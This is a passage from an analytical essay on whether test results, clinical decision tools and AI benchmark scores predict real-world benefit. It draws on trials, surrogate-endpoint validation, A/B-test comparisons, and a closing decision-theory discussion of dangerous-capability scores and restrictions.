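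A test's effects on patients' beliefs are even harder to model. In one trial, people with back pain who had an X-ray later reported more pain. But Staub and colleagues cite other evidence that imaging slightly improved how back pain patients felt, perhaps by reassuring them. Someone modeling a new back scan would therefore not know whether to count this effect as a benefit or a harm.

Linked evidence can in principle cover every way a test might improve health, but in practice many assessments leave some out. Dinnes, Davenport and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological review reveals essential gaps and inconsistencies in clinical claims*, examined 45 reports written to help health systems decide whether to use a test, covering 50 questions. For 28 of the 50, the reviewers could easily identify how the test was supposed to help patients. In 54% of the reviews, at least one way the test might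 affect patients, usually through timing or confidence, had no matching outcome.

### More trials or more models

Siontis and colleagues want more randomized trials of tests. Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks would often prefer models, because they think such trials are often impossible to do well within a reasonable budget and time.

In the clinic example, suppose that the gain in sensitivity could be anywhere from 15 to 25 points, that doctors would change treatment for between half and all of the extra cases, and that treatment lowers risk by 5 to 15 points. The model's estimate of the benefit would then range from 0.08 to 0.75 points. A trial with 10,000 patients would be very large for this field, but its interval would extend about 1.2 points on either side of the estimate. The model is more precise because it uses data from trials of the treatment, where everyone in one group receives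 it.

But the model's range is reliable only if its assumptions are right. If half of the extra cases would never have harmed the patient, the true benefit could be below the whole range, and the calculation would not reveal this. Even reasonable assumptions can be wrong. The fetal heart researchers believed that staff often failed to recognize abnormal traces. A model based on that belief would have predicted that alerts would prevent many injuries, but the trial found no benefit.

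Relying on models risks adopting tests that do nothing, or that harm people through overdiagnosis or in ways nobody thought to model. For example, the microsimulation of polyp detection software depends on an uncertain link between detection rates and later cancers. Relying on small trials risks rejecting a useful test because the trial was unlikely to detect its benefit. Small trials can also make a useless test look good by chance, and journals may be more likely to publish those results.

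*quis custodiet*, an article in The Pathologist, argues that a test with the same results as an existing one can replace it without a randomized trial, but that some tests for personalized medicine need a trial before doctors accept that they help patients. This seems right. Given the conditions in the previous sections, the best study depends on which step is uncertain, and a study of one step can be much smaller than a trial of the whole process.

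| What nobody knows | Study that would answer it | Patients needed in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the new test finds more cases | Both tests and a reference standard for everyone | 200 to 400 |
| Whether doctors treat the extra cases | Randomize patients to a test, and record treatment | About 2,400 |
| Whether treatment helps the extra cases | Randomize only discordant results | About 580, from 14,500 tested |
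| Whether the whole process improves health | Randomize patients to a test, and record complications | More than 170,000 |

The second row is based on the assumptions that doctors treat only people who test positive and that there are no false positives. Researchers would also need to check that the extra treatment goes to people who have the disease, as Theron and colleagues did by culturing samples from patients in both groups.

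Ferrante di Ruffano and Deeks are therefore right that a trial of the whole process is usually a poor first choice for a new scan or blood test. But their alternative works only if someone does the studies in the middle rows, and model builders often use assumptions instead. When a treatment is unproven for the extra cases, modeling cannot replace a trial of that treatment.

The balance may be different for software, because hospitals can randomize an alert automatically and researchers can often get deaths and admissions from records without contacting anyone. The X-ray prioritization trial included 93,326 X-rays and MASAI included 105,934 women, which would have been very hard with a test that needed a separate machine or a visit. But a trial as large as MASAI would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the benefit in the clinic example, so it could easily miss a real benefit.

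## Capability scores as stand-ins for real-world benefit

AI developers rarely have data on every step between a test result and a better outcome. What they usually have is a capability score, which is an AI system's result on a benchmark or another test of what it can do. Treating a high score as evidence that the system will help people requires five premises:

1. The score carries over to real cases.
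2. People use the system's output.
3. Using it changes what they do.
4. The changed action helps.
5. The gain exceeds the harms and costs.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true when the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A system can also help in other ways, such as saving time, so one false premise doesn't prove that it is useless.

The trials in earlier sections provide evidence for and against each premise.

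| Premise | Evidence against | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| The score carries over | Chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 95% of written cases, but people using them did so in under 35% | Reviewers rated 92% of the Kenyan tool's red-alert advice as safe and appropriate |
| People use the output | Kenyan clinicians fully followed only a fifth of that advice | Doctors planning care with GPT-4 scored as well as GPT-4 alone |
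| Use changes action | Fetal heart alerts brought births no sooner | ECG alerts led to more intensive care |
| The action helps | Kidney alerts prompted more tests and fluids, but patients did no better | Stroke treatment advice reduced new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths |
| The gain exceeds harms and costs | Polyp software may put 58 more people under surveillance for each cancer it prevents | Stroke treatment advice didn't significantly increase serious bleeding |

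Even willing users may not use a tool often. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial that randomized 238 physicians to usual care or one of two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Physicians who had a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other had no significant effect. If the first scribe saved time only in the visits where doctors used it, it must have saved roughly 30% in those visits.

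How often people follow a system can also depend on the trial's design. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a Wisconsin trial in which a judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all cases alike might ignore a score that appears half the time, but rely on it if it appeared every time. They also model judges who respond less as they see more high-risk warnings or more errors. A trial could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of using the system for everyone.

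### How medicine validates a surrogate

A score offered as evidence of benefit is a surrogate outcome, and surrogates have misled doctors before. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* gives the example of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths from heart rhythm problems. Another drug brought more patients with severe sepsis out of shock within 72 hours but also increased deaths.

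In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. As *Informed decision-making* explains, a valid surrogate is one for which testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid way of testing whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually break this down into four criteria. The treatment must affect the surrogate, it must affect the outcome, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last criterion can be written as:

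P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For a surrogate to stand in for an outcome, knowing which treatment a patient had must not help you predict the outcome any better once you know their surrogate result. For polyp detection software, people who had the same number of adenomas removed would have to get cancer later at the same rate in the software and control groups. That is doubtful, because the adenomas found with the software are smaller on average.

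The last criterion is hard to check. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that a single trial usually has too little power, so statisticians began combining many trials. Each trial supplies one data point, which pairs the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome. If treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome, researchers can use the surrogate to predict a new treatment's benefit. They often summarize the relationship with R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain.

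*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted ranking that puts this trial-level evidence first. Evidence that individual patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes ranks second, and biological plausibility ranks last.

Trial-level evidence supports blood pressure as a surrogate for cardiovascular events. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants. In those trials, treatments that lowered systolic pressure more also prevented more strokes and other cardiovascular events.

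Regulators often accept much weaker evidence. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* found that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved cancer drugs based on surrogates about 194 times since 1992. About a third of these approvals were the first to use the surrogate in that type of cancer, and in those cases the evidence linking it to survival was often weak or absent.

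### The same test for an AI benchmark

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the trial-level standard to AI products. The equivalent of a clinical trial is a change to a system, such as a new model or a new set of instructions. For each change, a team needs the difference in benchmark score and the difference in real outcomes, measured by an A/B test that randomly assigns users to the old or new version. Agreement between an AI judge and human graders on individual answers doesn't show which changes will help users.

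Schultzberg proves that neither Prentice's last criterion nor the trial-level relationship implies the other. For example, the surrogate could capture a change's whole effect in every A/B test, yet higher scores could help users in some tests and harm them in others. A score improvement would then not predict whether the next change will help.

Teams need to test many changes to measure the relationship, partly because random error in the scores and outcomes makes it look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true R² is 0.6, but the R² in the raw data would be only 0.24. By the standard formula, detecting a relationship that weak takes about 30 A/B tests, compared with about 10 if there were no error. In medicine, each test would be a trial of patient outcomes. Such a trial of the Kenyan tool would have needed about 40,000 patients, so 30 trials of that size would need more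 than a million.

Some technology companies have made this comparison with outcomes that are easier to measure.

| Source | Changes compared | Score | Real outcome | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 11 versions of a customer support agent | Failure rate judged by AI | Customer satisfaction | Strong |
| *A/B Agent* | Business strategies written by AI | Rating by another AI model | Results of online A/B tests | Correlation of 0.67 |
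| Gong and colleagues | 20 versions of a code suggestion system | Five benchmarks | Suggestions accepted or dismissed | Not significant |
| Schultzberg | 183 news headlines | Clarity rated by AI | Clicks | R² of 0.02 |

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive case, an AI agent that helps customers of the digital bank Nubank whose cards haven't arrived. Versions with lower failure rates on the bank's own tests also had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction measure by up to 37 points, while a version that barely improved on the tests had almost no effect on satisfaction.

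Nubank's tests were closely tied to the real task. Staff labeled real conversations, and the tests checked for specific failures, such as not looking up the delivery status. But later versions of the agent gained new abilities, such as ordering a replacement card, which would improve both the scores and customers' satisfaction. The relationship between scores and satisfaction might not hold for smaller changes. Schultzberg constructs an example in which the score doesn't predict the outcome within either of two groups of changes, but pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81.

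*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between an AI model's overall ratings of business strategies and the strategies' results in online tests. Squaring that correlation gives an R² of about 0.45, so the ratings are useful for choosing what to test but leave more than half of the variation in results unexplained.

GitHub Copilot suggests code as a programmer types. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark scores with the results of 20 A/B tests at Microsoft. No correlation they reported was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons. They analyzed two development phases separately, with at most ten tests in each, so even a correlation of 0.6 could have been due to chance.

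Versions of the coding assistant that scored higher on one benchmark tended to show programmers more suggestions, but programmers also dismissed more of them. A benchmark based on suggestions users had previously accepted or rejected predicted dismissals better.

The Microsoft team also changed the product around the model. With the final model alone, dismissals of suggestions rose by 12% compared with the previous system. When the team kept that model and made four changes to how the editor displayed suggestions, including not repeating ignored ones, dismissals fell by 10%. Chance could explain part of that fall, but the model's benchmark scores can't explain the difference between the two results, because the model was the same.

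Schultzberg's own data come from the news site Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI model rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get. These ratings explained almost none of the variation in clicks, even after correction for measurement error. Under the statistical model, a headline's rating would have to improve by 134 points on a 100-point scale before an editor could safely use the headline without a test. Schultzberg deliberately chose a poor match, since a vague headline can attract more clicks than a clear one. The result shows that precise scores can be useless for predicting an outcome they don't measure, but it isn't evidence that benchmarks usually fail.

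None of these four studies measured anyone's health. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) comes closest for medical benchmarks. It compared 85 language models' benchmark scores with 702 evaluations of the models on clinical tasks. The most predictive benchmark, MedQA, which uses US medical licensing exam questions, had a rank correlation of 0.59 with performance on the clinical tasks. The correlation was weaker for communicating with patients and managing their care.

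Most of the clinical tasks that Kim and Yoon call real-world performance were written cases, quizzes or board exam questions, and two-thirds of the evaluations were multiple choice. The correlation therefore mostly measures how well one test predicts another. It is evidence about whether scores carry over to similar cases, but it doesn't involve anyone using the output.

Even a well-validated benchmark can stop predicting A/B test results. Once a company starts releasing changes based on their benchmark scores, it no longer runs A/B tests on those changes and can't check whether the scores still predict the results. Schultzberg recommends continuing to test a random sample of them. Users also adapt to new systems. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives two models the same questions, whereas people may ask a better model different or harder ones. A benchmark and an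 A/B test could therefore rank the two models differently even if both measurements are correct.

### Claims of clinical value in multimodal AI

Few developers of medical AI collect the evidence needed for such comparisons, but most suggest that their models will be useful. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026) examined 177 studies of models that combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and laboratory results. Of these, 81 came from an earlier systematic review and 96 from a random sample of papers published in 2025 and 2026.

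| | Earlier review | Recent papers (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed potential clinical usefulness or improved care | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| Claimed improved care or outcomes | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Assessed whether the model would improve decisions, for example with net benefit | 9.9% | 24.1% |
| Tested the model prospectively | 0% | 0% |

About 22% of the studies assessed decisions. A prospective test here means running the model on new patients as they arrive, even if doctors can't see its predictions. Studies that neither assessed decisions nor tested a model prospectively were almost as likely to claim clinical value as the rest.

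Most claims were hedged, such as that a model "could support" clinical decisions, and these are hard to call false. More worryingly, about 32% of studies that had calculated a decision curve claimed that the model would improve care, compared with 6.5% of the others. A decision curve uses past data and assumes that doctors act on the predictions, so it can't show that care improved.

Feng included only studies that compared a combined model with a model using one kind of data. Clinical trials usually compare a model with ordinary care, so this rule may have excluded some trials. The result therefore applies to the papers that introduce these models and can't prove that none of the models has been tested on patients.

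The models' measured improvements, a median gain in AUC of 0.042, may also be too high. Some studies didn't test each kind of data separately, so they may have compared the combined model with a weak alternative. Among studies that did, leaving the best single-source model out of the comparison would have raised the average gain from 0.046 to 0.108.

### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI's HealthBench is a more realistic test than a multiple-choice exam. It gives a language model a health question or conversation, and another language model, GPT-4.1, checks the reply against criteria that clinicians wrote. One criterion might be that the reply contains no factual errors.

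OpenAI reported in July 2025 that its models' HealthBench performance had doubled from GPT-4o, the model the Kenyan trial tested, to o3. The company has since released stronger models. To learn whether the higher score means healthier patients, researchers would have to randomize clinicians to an older or a newer model and compare their patients' outcomes.

*Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that HealthBench can't measure whether advice works because its only standard of truth is clinicians' opinions. The paper examines 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether a reply was factually accurate. The clinicians disagreed with each other in 25% of the cases, and GPT-4.1 agreed with both of them in 66%.

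GPT-4.1 agreed with clinicians about as often as clinicians agreed with each other, but Kaul and Khurshid show that this level of agreement is compatible with GPT-4.1 being right in anywhere from 66% to 100% of cases. Without an independent record of what happened to patients, nobody can tell where in that range its accuracy falls.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of its criteria about clinical facts or decisions to guidelines or similar documents. They cite estimates that doctors follow guidelines 55% to 60% of the time and suggest that some departures reflect good judgment about individual patients.

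This criticism is weaker where guidelines are based on large trials. A reply that recommends a proven drug for high blood pressure is probably good advice, so following the guideline is a reasonable surrogate for benefit there. But Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman whose heart drug was causing swelling. A guideline-based AI tool recommended a higher dose of the diuretic she took for the swelling, while her doctor stopped the heart drug and reduced the diuretic. They chose her case to make the point, so it can't show how often this happens.

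A small error in an AI grader can also change which model appears better. In another of Schultzberg's examples, a new version of a system gives good answers 2 percentage points more often than the old one. If the grader is 3 points less likely to recognize a good answer from the new version than from the old one, the new version will score 0.25 points lower. Adding more questions would make this result more precise but would not correct the error.

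### A randomized trial of coding tools

The gap between expected and measured benefit also appears outside medicine. In 2025 the AI research organization METR published a randomized trial of AI coding tools. According to Lobentanzer, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, but took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

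Experts had also wrongly predicted time savings, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers. Lobentanzer attributes the slowdown to the time developers spent checking, correcting and integrating the AI's code.

An earlier trial had the opposite result. Freelance programmers who had GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 56% faster than those who didn't (interval 21% to 89%). That task was short, self-contained and the same for everyone, much like a benchmark problem. The two trials differed in other ways, including the developers' experience and the tools, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the tasks. But the web server result would have been a bad prediction for experienced developers working on large projects.

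METR's result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with newer tools, in which the raw results pointed towards faster work. However, many developers were no longer willing to do some tasks without AI and left them out of the experiment. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the experiment would have underestimated its benefit. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, but couldn't say reliably by how much.

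The developers mistakenly believed they had worked faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys of AI users. Lobentanzer also cites a study of 252 physicians with AI scribes. Of these, 86.5% thought they spent less time on notes, but their impressions were unrelated to the measured change in time.

### Newer models and automation

METR's update supports the general objection that the models tested in this field are obsolete by the time the results appear. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far behind the best models of late 2026. A null result for an old model doesn't show that a new one will fail, especially if the old model's errors caused the null result.

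A better model mostly strengthens the premise that the score carries over to real cases. It can't make a kidney alert useful if doctors have no effective treatment, and the alert that Wilson and colleagues tested was already almost perfect. It also can't bring forward a CT scan if the hospital has no free appointments. Better models could improve the other steps too, for example by asking patients about missing symptoms or explaining advice more persuasively. Researchers can test this, but a higher score on written questions doesn't show it.

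Automation is a stronger reply, because a system that can act on its own doesn't need a clinician to follow its advice. The first version of Nubank's customer service agent could only look up information and transfer the customer to a human. Later versions could order a new card themselves, and the share of customers who solved their problem without human help rose by 29 percentage points, though that gain came from several changes at once.

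In medicine, automation removes fewer of the uncertain steps. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) points out that patients may describe their symptoms incompletely, that they get their answers through a conversation, and that they must then act on those answers correctly. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study lost most of their accuracy at these steps. Removing the doctor leaves all these steps in place and takes away someone who might have caught the model's mistakes.

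### Comparing models

Some researchers defend benchmarks as a way of comparing models, without any claim about real-world benefit. There is good evidence that rankings can be more reliable than scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that ranked highest on the old test set still ranked highest on the new one.

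However, both test sets measured the same skill in the same way. The Microsoft results are a better guide to whether a ranking will carry over to what users do, but they don't establish that it will. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that the best model is better than no model, or that its advantage is worth the cost.

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* recommends using benchmarks to find promising models but not to justify putting them into clinics. That seems right for medicine. A benchmark costs little to run, and a team with 20 candidate models can't run 20 trials of patient outcomes. The weak evidence from benchmarks is much better than choosing a model at random.

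### When the output is the benefit

In some cases, few steps separate a capability score from a real-world benefit. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a theorem is true, and an AI system writes a proof that a proof-checking program accepts. The mathematician doesn't need to trust the AI system, and no patient has to follow its advice. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the theorem the mathematician had in mind, which someone can check by reading the statement.

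In theorem proving, the score can also measure the benefit directly. A system that proves 30 of 100 open theorems has produced 30 useful results if mathematicians care about those theorems. Whether the proofs later lead to a better engine or drug is a separate question that depends on further premises.

Machine-checked proofs about software are slightly further from real-world benefit. A proof can establish with certainty that a program never reads the wrong part of memory, but users are safer only if attackers would otherwise have exploited such an error and the organization installs the proven version.

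### Scores as warnings of harm

Developers and governments also test whether AI systems could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A high score on these tests is a warning, but the inference from score to harm has similar weaknesses. For harm to follow, the ability has to carry over from the test to a real attempt, someone has to try to misuse the system, the system has to provide help that the person couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the attempt has to succeed.

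Weak evidence can still be a good reason for caution, because how much evidence a decision needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. The threshold for treating a patient, H / (H + B), also applies here if H is the harm from acting wrongly and B is the benefit from acting rightly.

Suppose a hospital would lose 1 unit by buying a useless tool and gain 2 units by buying a useful one. It should buy the tool only if the chance that it is useful exceeds 1/3. Now suppose that restricting a harmless AI system would cause a loss of 1 unit, while restricting a dangerous one would prevent a loss of 99 units. The restriction is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 1%.

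If each of the four premises about harm had only a 50% chance of being true given the others, the chance of harm would be about 6%. That is far too low to justify the hospital's purchase, but it is six times the threshold for restricting the system. A score can therefore be a good reason to take precautions even when it is poor evidence that harm will happen.

Schultzberg's method involves a similar trade-off. In the worked example, a team that accepts a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help users needs a score improvement of 2.9 points. By the same formula, a team that accepts only a 1% risk needs 5.4 points. Teams can set different limits for wrongly releasing a change and wrongly abandoning one.

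Other differences between benefit and harm support the same conclusion. A claim that a medical tool is beneficial is usually about the average patient, so the gains to some patients must outweigh any harm to others. A weapon or a cyberattack needs only one person to succeed, and that person can ask an AI system many times and keep the answer that works. Researchers also can't run a randomized trial of real attacks, but they can randomize volunteers to attempt a safe substitute task with or without the AI system, which at least shows whether it helps more than a search engine does.

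A low score is much weaker reassurance, because the testers may not have found the best way to use the system, and someone could improve it after release by giving it better tools. If a 1% chance of serious harm is enough to justify a restriction, removing the restriction requires strong evidence that the chance is below 1%, and a few failed attempts can't provide that. Even 100 independent attempts without a success leave a success rate of up to about 3% plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

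This argument doesn't justify every restriction. Nobody can measure the 99 in the example, and anyone who wants a restriction can make it look worthwhile by assuming a large enough disaster. Restrictions can also do harm. For example, a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses might also block a doctor treating an infected patient. If the restriction did 20 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 17%, and a 6% chance of the harm it is meant to prevent would no longer justify it. Precautions that do little harm and can be reversed, such as further testing before release, are therefore much easier to justify from a test score than a permanent ban.
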